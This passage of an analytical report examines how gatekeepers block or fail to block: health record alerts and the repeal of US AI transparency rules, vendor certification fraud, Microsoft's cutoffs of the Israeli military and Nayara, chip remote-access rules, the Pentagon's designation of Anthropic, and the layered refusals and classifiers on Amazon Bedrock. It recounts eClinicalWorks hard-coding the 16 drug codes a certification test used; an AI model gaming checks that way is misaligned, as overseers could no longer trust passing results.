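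Removals also provide almost no evidence of over-enforcement. When Apple rejects a lawful app before publication, customers never learn that it existed, and a developer who depends on the store may quietly change the app rather than complain. The mistakes that people can count are therefore mostly apps that the stores wrongly let in. The senators have asked Apple, Google and Meta to explain by 9 December how they vet AI image tools, but did not ask how many lawful apps the stores turn away.

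## Case records: health record systems

Health record systems apply rules at a finer level than app stores do, such as to a single prescription, blank field or request for a patient's file. In the United States, 96% of hospitals had federally certified record software in 2021, according to the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC, 2025), which runs the certification programme. Hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes, so the government can influence the AI tools in that software by setting conditions for vendors. It did so in a late 2023 rule, but most of those conditions will lapse on 28 December 2026.

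### How the software stops a doctor

Suppose a doctor wants to prescribe an antibiotic for a patient who already takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The software first checks the doctor's permissions, since a student may be able to read the record but not order drugs. The order form suggests a dose and quantity, and doesn't let the doctor continue while a mandatory field is blank. When the doctor signs, the software compares the order with the patient's other drugs and allergies. If it finds a dangerous combination, it may show a warning the doctor can dismiss (a soft stop) or refuse the order (a hard stop). The vendor supplies these functions with default settings, and hospital staff decide which alerts to turn on, who sees them and whether they are soft or hard stops.

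Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) ran a randomised trial, with 1,981 clinicians, of a near-total block on ordering warfarin together with an antibiotic that interacts with it. Clinicians who met the block dropped the order 57% of the time, against 14% in the comparison group. The researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed. The law lets doctors prescribe the two drugs together and monitor the patient closely, so the software was stricter than the law for those four patients.

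Defaults are less restrictive but also change what doctors do. Delgado and colleagues (2018) studied two emergency departments that set the default opioid prescription to 10 tablets. The share of prescriptions for exactly 10 rose from 21% to 43%, although doctors could still type any number.

### Thirty-one facts about each AI tool

The 2023 rule, HTI-1, applies to decision support (software that advises clinicians). It separates rules-based tools, which follow a written guideline, from predictive ones, which use "algorithms or models that derive relationships from training data". According to ONC's *What New CDS Regulation Means for You* (2024), the second category includes models that predict sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), models that predict missed appointments, and language models that write clinical notes.

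Vendors don't have to offer predictive tools. Those that do must supply "source attributes", facts about how each tool works and who made it, as Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains. The regulation, reproduced in ONC's *Decision support interventions*, lists 31 attributes for a predictive tool and 13 for a rules-based one. Vendors may leave out some of the 31 if the software indicates that the information isn't available.

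| What the 31 attributes describe | Number | May be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, the funder and the type of output | 4 | 0 |
| Intended use, patients, users and role in the decision | 4 | 0 |
| Uses to avoid, known risks and limits | 2 | 0 |
| Training data and inputs | 4 | 0 |
| Steps taken to make the tool fair | 2 | 0 |
| How someone tested it on outside data | 4 | 4 |
| Measured performance | 5 | 3 |
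| Monitoring over time, including local results | 4 | 2 |
| Schedule for updates and corrections | 2 | 2 |

The 11 disclosures that may be missing under HTI-1 include the ones a hospital would most want: whether the tool works on data from elsewhere, whether it works on the hospital's own patients, and whether it has improved patients' health. A vendor could therefore comply fully without testing the tool beyond the data it was built on. HTI-1 required disclosure and risk management, and left hospitals to judge whether a tool was good enough. ONC's guide told clinicians to treat missing information as a warning about the tool's quality.

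A vendor must fill in the list only for tools it supplies as part of its own certified product. If a hospital buys a model from another company or builds one, the record system must still provide the same 31 fields, but the vendor does not have to obtain the information to fill them in. According to Crowell & Moring's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024), this holds even when the outside tool uses the record system's data and shows its results on the record system's screens. A doctor may therefore see a fully described score next to one whose fields are empty.

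HTI-1 also limited vendors' gatekeeping by requiring certified systems to let hospitals switch on predictive tools from other developers, even if the vendor sells a competing one.

### What Epic publishes and what clinicians see

Epic, the largest supplier of record systems to US hospitals, published its risk practices in *Predictive DSI* (2025). It analyses the eight characteristics that HTI-1 requires vendors to analyse for each tool: validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy. Expert reviewers must approve the risk analysis before release. Epic checks its own models quarterly or twice a year and sometimes withdraws them.

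Epic's document closely matches the HTI-1 regulation, including in what it leaves open. Neither sets a minimum accuracy. Epic lists checks that it "may use" for high-risk models and scales the depth of its analysis to the tool's complexity and purpose. That is sensible, but an outsider can't tell from the document which checks a particular model went through. Epic also gives hospitals software for testing a model on their own patients and monitoring its performance for declines, which leaves much of the work to the hospitals.

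A vendor's test results can differ widely from a hospital's. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) measured 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital. At the threshold they tested, the model raised alerts in 6,971 of 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model flagged 843 of them, so it missed two-thirds of the cases, and about seven in eight of its alerts were false. Epic disputed the findings and later revised the model. The study predates HTI-1, which would not have required Epic to run such a test, only to say so if it had no results.

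Clinicians usually see only the output, such as a score, a coloured flag or a pop-up, sometimes with the factors behind it. Hospitals decide whether clinicians can open the 31 source attributes, because ONC made access "a customer-level decision". Its guide urged clinicians to tell their managers and vendors, "show me the source attributes!"

### The repeal

In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule called HTI-5 that would drop the source attributes and the risk-management duty. It said it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened an attribute since they became available at the start of 2025. It had earlier estimated that better-informed choices of sepsis software could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but now found no sign of such benefits. Vendors had also complained that other companies selling similar AI faced no equivalent duties. President Trump's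 order to remove barriers to American AI was a further reason.

Evidence of this kind is thin. Few outsiders can see what hospital staff click on, and the main source for the claim that clinicians lacked time to read the attributes was a letter from the vendors' own association. The attributes had also been available for less than a year. The bigger weakness is that ONC looked mostly at use at the bedside. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), a commentary on AI in medicine, reports that some public comments pointed out that the real readers are the hospital teams that buy and check software. A hospital committee may read a description only once, before purchase.

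ONC issued the final rule on 26 October 2026. It removed far less than ONC had proposed. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) counted 34 of 60 certification criteria marked for removal. Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the final rule removed 14 and revised seven. But it did remove the AI transparency duties, although a large majority of comments on them opposed the change. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the vendors, was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations.

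The repeal does not take effect until 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's auditors. Until then, vendors are legally required to keep the attributes up to date. After that, hospitals can still demand the same information in their purchase contracts, and large hospital groups may well get it. Small hospitals have less bargaining power, so the repeal will probably affect them more.

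ONC had already declined to enforce part of its HTI-1 rule before changing the regulation. The rule required certified systems to be able to record details such as a patient's pronouns and gender identity, but ONC announced that it would take no action over software that lacked these fields.

### Practice Fusion: an alert with a sponsor

In January 2020 the US Justice Department announced that Practice Fusion, a vendor of record software for doctors' offices, would pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil cases. The company admitted taking nearly $1 million in kickbacks from an opioid maker in return for using its software to influence prescriptions. Purdue Pharma, which makes OxyContin, pleaded guilty later that year to a conspiracy charge that covered its payments to Practice Fusion.

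The money paid for a pop-up alert that prompted doctors to record how much pain a patient was in, then offered a menu of treatments that included opioids. The department alleged that drug companies that sponsored alerts could help choose the medical guidelines behind them, set the conditions that triggered them and sometimes draft the wording. This alert was meant to sell more long-acting opioids, while official US guidance advised doctors to try other treatments first. It ran from 2016 until spring 2019, and Bloomberg reported that it appeared about 230 million times.

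To a doctor, the alert looked like any other clinical advice. The company that decided when it appeared had sold part of that decision, so no one had to override a rule or falsify a record. The drift toward opioids was also hard to notice from a single case, since an opioid is sometimes the right treatment for severe pain.

Of the $145 million, about $26 million was a criminal fine and forfeiture, more than 25 times the opioid maker's payment. The remaining $118.6 million settled civil claims, which also covered alerts sponsored by other drug companies and allegations that Practice Fusion had obtained certification dishonestly. Practice Fusion avoided a criminal conviction by accepting the conditions of a deferred prosecution agreement.

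Certification rules already required vendors to disclose the funding source of rules-based alerts while this alert was running, and HTI-1 kept that requirement. The requirement didn't prevent the scheme, and a company willing to hide a kickback may also leave the field blank or enter something misleading. Still, a false entry gives investigators evidence they can find. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists the funding paragraph among those that HTI-5 deletes. Kickbacks remain a crime, but from 28 December a certified vendor won't have to tell doctors who paid for an alert.

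### eClinicalWorks: sixteen drug codes

Certification is only as reliable as the test behind it. In May 2017, another vendor, eClinicalWorks, along with three founders and three employees, agreed to pay a total of $155 million to settle a lawsuit over false certification. The company and the founders were jointly responsible for nearly all of it. One developer paid $50,000, and two project managers paid $15,000 each.

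Certified software had to use a standard set of drug codes so that a prescription written in one system would mean the same thing in another. According to the Justice Department, eClinicalWorks knew which 16 codes the certification test would use and typed them directly into its software, instead of letting the software look up any code in the full database. The software passed the test, but the department alleged that it also sometimes failed to record orders for scans reliably or to check for drug interactions, and that its log of users' actions was inaccurate.

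Doctors who bought the software then claimed federal payments for using certified records, so the government paid them for using a product that didn't meet the standard. A software technician who had worked for New York City discovered the problems, sued on the government's behalf and received about $30 million. eClinicalWorks settled without admitting liability, but it had to accept five years of independent oversight, give customers corrected software for free and let them move their data to a rival without penalty. The last condition matters because doctors can't easily leave a vendor they no longer trust if they can't take their records with them.

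### What settled cases can show

These two cases don't show how often this happens, because investigators follow whistleblowers and large sums of government money. Companies also settle partly to avoid the expense and risk of a trial. The civil claims against both companies remain allegations, although Practice Fusion admitted the central facts of the opioid scheme.

The cases are better evidence of what the safeguards miss. Certifiers approved software that included only 16 drug codes, and a sponsored alert ran in doctors' offices for more than two years. Other settlements suggest that the eClinicalWorks method wasn't unique. NextGen paid $31 million in 2023 over claims that it had used a separate program built only to pass the certification tests. Greenway Health paid $57 million in 2019 over claims that it had also misled its certifier.

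Most vendors have never faced such a case, and deliberate fraud is a poor model for an honest company's mistakes. But the eClinicalWorks trick worked because the certifier tested only part of the rule, and an honest company's faulty program can pass for the same reason. The bankruptcy tools in the earlier experiments had mistakes that their makers didn't see, though no money was at stake.

### Epic, Particle Health and "treatment"

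US privacy law lets doctors and hospitals share a patient's record for treatment without asking the patient. Carequality, a national network for exchanging records, builds on this by generally requiring its members to answer requests made for treatment, while letting them refuse many others. The company requesting a record states the purpose, and the system that sends it can't track what happens to the record afterwards.

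Particle Health, a start-up, fetches records through the network for its own customers. In March 2024 Epic stopped answering requests from some of them. Epic said its monitoring had found that some customers were requesting many records from particular areas without sending back new medical information, which a clinic treating the patients would normally do. It suspected that some weren't treating anyone, and said that one appeared to be looking for people who could join lawsuits. Epic opened a formal dispute with Carequality and said that a council of its hospital customers had reviewed the matter.

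Particle sued Epic in federal court in New York in September 2024, arguing that Epic had cut off legitimate customers to protect its own business of supplying records to insurers. A year later the judge dismissed some of Particle's claims but let the main monopolisation claims go forward. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's account of the facts is true, so the ruling doesn't settle why Epic acted or what the requests were for.

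Some cases are borderline under the definition of "treatment". A company that reviews records for gaps in a patient's care, on a doctor's behalf but paid by an insurer, could plausibly fall inside or outside it. Pattern monitoring can't resolve this. It can find customers who behave unlike a clinic, for example by taking in records and returning nothing to the network, but some lawful services, such as one-off second opinions, do the same.

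Epic's strongest argument is that a hospital can't take back a record once it has gone to the wrong company. Patients never agreed to let lawyers search their files, and a network that accepts every claim of "treatment" will eventually release many records for other purposes. On that view, the network had not been enforcing its own rule strictly enough until Epic intervened.

The earlier model of when to block shows why the decision still shouldn't rest with Epic alone. Particle's customers weren't paying Epic, so refusing a lawful one cost it very little. If Epic also gained from weakening a competitor by more than that cost, then under the model it would refuse even customers it knew to be honest. US law counters this incentive by banning "information blocking", which is unreasonable interference with access to health records. Vendors can be fined up to $1 million per violation. HTI-5 leaves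 that ban in place, and ONC postponed the changes it had proposed. However, the ban has exceptions for privacy and security, so the dispute about what a request is for would come up again in an information-blocking case.

Epic both detected the suspected breach and imposed the first penalty, before Carequality had ruled. A court would separate those two roles. Hospitals that used Epic's software were formally the ones refusing to share records, but most had no practical way to judge the requests themselves.

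### Alerts that break without anyone noticing

Most drift in record systems probably has more ordinary causes than fraud or rivalry. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) described four alert malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. An alert reminding doctors to test the thyroid of patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug, stopped recognising new patients after someone changed the drug's internal code elsewhere in the system. Another, which prompted lead tests for young children, stopped after an accidental edit. A software upgrade made many other alerts appear for the wrong patients. A fault in an outside company's drug classification caused an alert to recommend drugs such as aspirin for patients already taking one.

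None of these changes altered the hospital's medical policy. The researchers also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee such systems. Of those who replied, 93% had seen at least one malfunction, and two-thirds saw at least one a year. The sample was small, and people who had had a bad experience may have been more likely to answer, so the survey is better evidence of how familiar the problem is than of how many alerts are broken at any moment.

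A missing alert is harder to notice than a wrong one, which someone eventually complains about. HTI-1 requires record systems to let hospitals export data on how clinicians responded to rules-based alerts, and the HTI-5 proposal kept this function. The exported data can reveal an alert that everyone ignores, but an alert that has stopped working shows up only as a gap that someone has to look for.

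The US Department of Veterans Affairs had a larger failure while replacing its old record system with one from Oracle. In March 2024 the department's inspector general reported that a coding error had sent wrong drug identifiers from hospitals on the new system to hospitals on the old one. When a veteran visited a hospital on the old system, the software there might check a new prescription against an incorrect list of drugs and allergies. About 250,000 veterans were potentially affected. The old system's safety rules hadn't changed and its software worked as designed, but it applied the rules to incorrect data.

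Medication checks in health record systems miss many dangerous orders even when nothing has broken. Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020) used results from a test in which hospital staff enter dangerous orders for imaginary patients and record whether the software warns them. The average hospital's system caught 54% of the problems in 2009 and 66% in 2018, so it still missed about one in three. The test doesn't measure how often the systems interrupt harmless orders.

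### Which AI tools are running?

A hospital can't find out that an AI tool is broken or stale unless it knows it has the tool. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals, 65% of which used AI or other predictive models. Of those hospitals, 79% got models from their record system vendor. Only 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked one for bias.

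Hospitals supplied these answers themselves, and a hospital can report only on the tools it knows about. A complete list is hard to keep because the legal definition covers predictors of missed appointments as well as sepsis alarms, and a software update can add a tool that nobody at the hospital chose separately. HTI-1 didn't require hospitals to keep such a list, but its 31 fields gave them a place to put one, including for tools from other companies. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) called HTI-1 the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records, and nothing at the federal level replaces it.

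Vendors can argue that a hospital is often better off with their tools than with its own. Epic has more engineers and data than almost any hospital, and when one customer reports a fault, it can fix the fault for all of them. This argument is strong for small hospitals, which rarely have staff who could build or test a model. It gives less reason to expect consistent results across hospitals, because Classen and colleagues found that hospitals using the same vendor's software often had quite different safety scores. Much of that difference comes from each hospital's own settings, which a vendor's pre-release tests don't cover.

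## Case records: cloud providers cutting off customers

Epic could see which records Particle's customers asked for and what they sent back. A cloud provider may know less about a customer because it has promised not to open the customer's files. Yet when it closes an account, the customer can lose storage, email and AI services all at once.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the services it sold to Israel's defence ministry. The company based this on its standard terms of service, which apply to every customer and, according to Microsoft, prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

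An earlier review had found no evidence that the ministry breached Microsoft's terms. In February, the Associated Press (AP) had reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products rose sharply after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. For the review, Microsoft interviewed dozens of employees, went through documents and hired an outside firm. Microsoft (2025) announced the finding in May, in a statement that summarised the terms as prohibiting uses that harm people or affect them in ways the law forbids. The statement did not mention mass surveillance.

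On 6 August The Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, published much more specific allegations, which Berger (2025) summarises in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*. Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, had reportedly used Azure since 2022 to store intercepted phone calls between Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to lead a second review.

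Seven weeks after the article, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of it. Microsoft had therefore disabled specified subscriptions, including particular cloud storage and AI services. The evidence came from Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails, and covered the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith said Microsoft had never opened the ministry's files. He thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments kept it from obtaining.

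Microsoft presumably had many of the same records in May, so lack of access can't fully explain why the first review found nothing. The reviewers may not have known what to look for. A bill for 11,500 terabytes could be for backups, video or phone calls, and it becomes evidence of surveillance only when someone who knows the project identifies the files.

### What Microsoft could not see

Microsoft said in its May statement that it could not see how customers use its software on their own servers, or the Israeli government's cloud work with other providers. It also had no view of the files on Azure, because it had promised its customers privacy.

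Filters that check AI requests one at a time would probably not have caught the breach, which lay in the scale of the collection and in whose calls were collected. A request to translate a phone call looks much the same whether the recording came from a court-approved wiretap or from the interception of a whole population's calls.

According to *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*, an AP report carried by SecurityWeek, Microsoft's internal data linked several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, and the Israeli military had hundreds of others. Microsoft would not say whether Unit 8200 was the unit that had lost access, or how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance work to another subscription.

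An Israeli security official told AP that the decision did "no damage" to the military's operational capabilities. Berger reports that, according to other officials, the unit had expected the decision and backed up its data first. Hossam Nasr, one of more than a dozen Microsoft employees who lost their jobs or faced arrest after protests, called the decision unprecedented but said it covered only a small subset of services. The official had a reason to play down the damage and Nasr had a reason to ask for more, so their accounts are only modest evidence that the practical effect was small, and they don't show whether the surveillance continued elsewhere.

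Two weeks later, Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups published a letter they had sent Microsoft privately. EFF welcomed Microsoft's step and said that neither Google nor Amazon had replied substantively to similar letters. One company's contractual ban on mass surveillance has little effect if the customer can move the same work to a rival that doesn't enforce such a ban.

If The Guardian's account is right, Microsoft did not fully enforce its own terms for about three years. The breach was profitable for Microsoft and hard to detect, as the theory would predict, but the record doesn't show which factor mattered more.

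Berger also worries that a company that can switch off a government's surveillance could mistakenly switch off a lawful programme that protects people. No public rule sets out how it should decide. Berger suggests that US lawmakers consider whether government should have a say, but warns that they might restrict companies too hastily. Microsoft's decision at least followed weeks of review, and the company discussed it with the ministry.

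### Nayara Energy and European sanctions

On 18 July 2025 the EU added Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, to its sanctions against Russia, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara, as WorldECR (2025) reported. Before the end of the month, Microsoft cut off Nayara's email, Teams messaging and other services. Nayara, which has about 8% of India's refining capacity according to S&P Global, said it had lost access to its own data and blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions.

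Nayara asked the Delhi High Court for an interim order restoring the services. The court told Microsoft on 28 July to respond, and Microsoft restored them all on 30 July, before the hearing. Rediff (2025) reported that the court recorded the immediate complaint as resolved, told Microsoft to address any further concerns and allowed Nayara to return to court if the problem recurred. The court did not rule on what the sanctions required, though Nayara described the outcome as a decision in its favour.

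According to Dhanam's *Delhi HC notice to Microsoft over suspension of services*, Nayara argued that EU sanctions bind neither India nor the United States. That is broadly correct, but the EU's asset-freeze regulation, 269/2014, applies within the EU, to companies incorporated there, and to any other company for business it does wholly or partly in the EU. Microsoft is American, so its duty depended on whether, for example, an Irish subsidiary or a European data centre helped to serve Nayara.

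Whether the regulation covers email is also arguable. It forbids making "economic resources" available to a listed company. These are assets that the company could use to obtain money, goods or services, and a software subscription may or may not count.

Microsoft's quick reversal suggests that it could lawfully serve Nayara, perhaps by changing which subsidiary or data centre did the work. If so, the suspension went further than the law required. This is the more likely reading, but no court has tested it, and Microsoft did not answer reporters' questions at the time.

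The regulation encourages this kind of mistake. A company that withholds resources in good faith is not liable unless it was negligent, while a company that wrongly keeps serving a listed customer can face penalties. In the earlier model of when to block, EU law makes L large and V small. An Indian court doesn't have to honour the protection for good-faith mistakes, so Nayara's petition made it riskier for Microsoft to refuse service, and Microsoft restored it within two days.

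The difference in penalties may also explain why Microsoft took seven weeks to act against an intelligence unit but only days to act against a refinery. Sanctions apply as soon as the EU publishes them, whereas nobody fines Microsoft for enforcing its own terms slowly. The defence ministry may also have been a more valuable customer, but two cases under such different rules aren't enough to show how much that mattered.

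### Identity checks for renting computing power

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, a version of the verifier role that Heim and colleagues proposed. Providers would have collected names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, and looked for the real owners behind a company. They would also have reported foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

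The proposal was based on two presidential orders, a 2021 order about foreign hackers who rent American servers and Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for the part about AI. The department had not finished the rule when the Biden administration ended, and it appears not to have issued a final version after Executive Order 14110 was revoked.

Identity checks have since returned as a condition for buying chips. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* describes the January 2026 US licence conditions for exporting Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip. Applicants must submit the recipient's procedures for knowing its customers and stopping unauthorised remote access, and list the remote users the recipient intends to serve in China and certain other countries. Because these conditions apply to the chips, they can cover data centres that a US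 cloud rule would have missed.

Identity checks can establish who opened an account without showing whom it serves. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, relays a New York Times report that the firm Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre on behalf of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. If the report is right, even a perfect check of Speedmatrix's identity would not have revealed that Alibaba was the real user.

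### The chip rule of November 2026

For years US export law controlled where advanced chips went but not who used them over the internet. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, advised that providing cloud computing was not itself an export. It confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore often rent one in Malaysia.

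The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, narrows this gap. A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips abroad, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. BIS decides applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, don't count.

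The amount counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is roughly the trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

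The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, which share resources and workloads as one. If a Chinese company rents 600 H100s at each of two sites, it uses about 9.5 million TPP per site, which is under the limit. If the sites are linked, the total is 19 million, which is well over it.

Even after the chips arrive, a data centre's owner or operator may need a licence if the data centre starts providing that much computing power to a Chinese company. Data centres that were already doing so must obtain one within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The rule is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable.

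### What a data centre has to find out

In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids the facts. A data centre therefore can't protect itself by asking no questions. BIS expects "robust due diligence", but each fact that a provider needs can mislead it:

| What the provider has to establish | How a restricted customer gets through | How a permitted customer gets refused |
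|---|---|---|
| Where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters | A holding company elsewhere hides a Chinese parent | The provider treats a Chinese founder or minority investor as a Chinese headquarters |
| Whom the computing power serves | A contractor rents the chips for someone else | The provider turns away all resellers |
| Whether the amount exceeds 12 million TPP | The provider overlooks a link between two sites | The provider adds up sites that share an owner but no workloads |
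| Whether the work is a commercial recommender system | The customer says so but trains a language model | The provider ignores the exception because it can't check the claim |
| Whether any of this has changed | The provider checks only when the customer signs up | The provider relies on an old record of a parent that has since sold the company |

The error over founders and investors is especially easy to make because BIS tells companies to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the restricted countries, while the licence requirement depends on where the headquarters are. A Chinese shareholder is a reason to ask more questions but does not by itself mean that the provider needs a licence. A compliance department that wants one simple test may well merge the ownership check with the licence requirement.

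Earlier BIS guidance for chip sellers lists some warning signs that also fit honest companies. According to Coalfire, a security company, these include having little online presence and having bought no advanced chips before October 2022, when the US first imposed broad limits on them. Many AI start-ups did not exist then. Crowell & Moring mentions more telling signs, such as a buyer that gives no final delivery address or a data centre that can't confirm it has the infrastructure to run the chips.

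Export penalties push providers towards refusing customers. Civil fines can reach twice the value of a transaction. If a provider makes a 20% profit on a deal and a breach would cost it 200% of the deal's value, the model gives a threshold of 0.2 / (0.2 + 2), so the provider should refuse once it thinks a breach is more than about 9% likely. The risk of losing its chip supply would lower the threshold further, and the rule sets no penalty for turning away a permitted customer.

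However, the customers most affected are valuable. At an illustrative $2 an hour per chip, 760 H100s bring in about $13 million a year, which is enough to pay for a careful investigation or a licence application. Smaller Chinese customers are probably at greater risk of wrongful refusal, because a provider may find it simpler to refuse them all than to keep measuring how close they come to the limit.

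The rule is also too new for anyone to know its error rates. Most chip exports to Malaysia and four other countries now need a licence because BIS considers diversion more likely there. Malaysia is preparing its own advice for data centres about companies on US blacklists, and its operators may apply that advice on top of the American rule.

### When the supplier is the risk

Unit 8200 was reportedly able to back up its data before Microsoft cut it off. Berger expects that if such decisions become common, security agencies may stop relying on private companies, especially foreign ones. The US government raised a related objection to Anthropic, an American company whose AI model Claude the Pentagon used.

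Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the history from the court's opinion. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work but still barred customers from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept, but it refused.

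On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. Anthropic challenged the decision in the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled against the company by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continued use of Claude by the department or its contractors was a risk covered by the law.

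The government argued that Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may lawfully do, and that a private company gains a partial veto if it adds its own limits. It also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, agrees that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Microsoft's decision about the Israeli unit shows that a supplier can withdraw a service from a military customer.

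Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. In the petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. A federal court in California had already found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

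Few people would dispute the Pentagon's right to buy AI models from another company. The designation goes further because it also covers contractors' use of Claude in the department's systems. The reasoning about control is also hard to limit to Anthropic, since most companies that host or update an AI model can change how it behaves. Defenders of the ruling can answer that Anthropic's refusal was relevant evidence of how it might use that ability. Anthropic's supporters can reply that openly stating its limits in a contract negotiation is very different from sabotage.

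The designation remains in force while the court considers the petition. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court appears not to have ruled on the petition by early December.

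If the ruling stands, other suppliers will have more to lose by refusing the government than by refusing any other customer. Some will probably accept the "any lawful use" wording, which would leave them no contractual ground for stopping a lawful use. The department would then be limited by the law and its own oversight, while other customers would still have to follow the supplier's stricter terms.

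## AI platforms: several sets of rules on one request

The Pentagon objected to a supplier that added its own limits to those in the law. Ordinary customers who rent an AI model through a cloud platform usually accept limits from two companies, the one that made the model and the one that hosts it. Many add a third set of limits for their own users.

### What can stop a request

Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), hosts models from many developers. Suppose a hospital's security team uses it to ask Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in the hospital's patient portal. An attacker could ask exactly the same question.

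The hospital may have set up its own guardrail, for example to block prompts that contain patients' names. AWS sells a configurable filter for this, so the hospital can loosen it at any time.

Anthropic's classifiers screen for risky cybersecurity and biology content. For the earlier Fable 5, AWS documents that a blocked request returns a successful response marked "refusal", with the category of restriction. Software that counts only failed calls would miss these blocks. When AWS launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 would answer such prompts instead, at the Opus price. The model of when to block discussed earlier left out this fallback, which reduces the harm a wrongful block does to both sides.

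Fable itself may also refuse a request, because developers train models to refuse some requests. AWS separately checks for breaches of its own terms and the model makers' terms, and for apparent child sexual abuse material in images. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, such an image may produce a ValidationException error. A customer can get the same error if its data settings don't permit the model it requested, so the error's name alone doesn't show whether the cause was a suspected abuse image or a data setting.

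AWS then keeps the prompt and the answer for up to 30 days, while software checks them for misuse and AWS staff may read some of them. If AWS suspects a breach, it emails questions to the address on the account, and it can suspend a customer who doesn't reply. A hospital that doesn't check that mailbox could therefore lose the service without having broken any rule on AI use.

| Rule or check | Who can change it | What the hospital can do about a mistake |
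|---|---|---|
| The hospital's guardrail | The hospital | Change the settings |
| Refusals trained into the model | Anthropic, in a new version | Reword the prompt or choose another model |
| Anthropic's classifiers | Anthropic | Accept the weaker model's answer, or apply for a version with fewer limits |
| AWS's abuse detection | AWS | Contact AWS Support |
| 30-day retention and review | Anthropic, which requires it, and AWS, which carries it out | Ask for an exemption |
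| Suspension | AWS or Anthropic | Answer the company's questions and negotiate |

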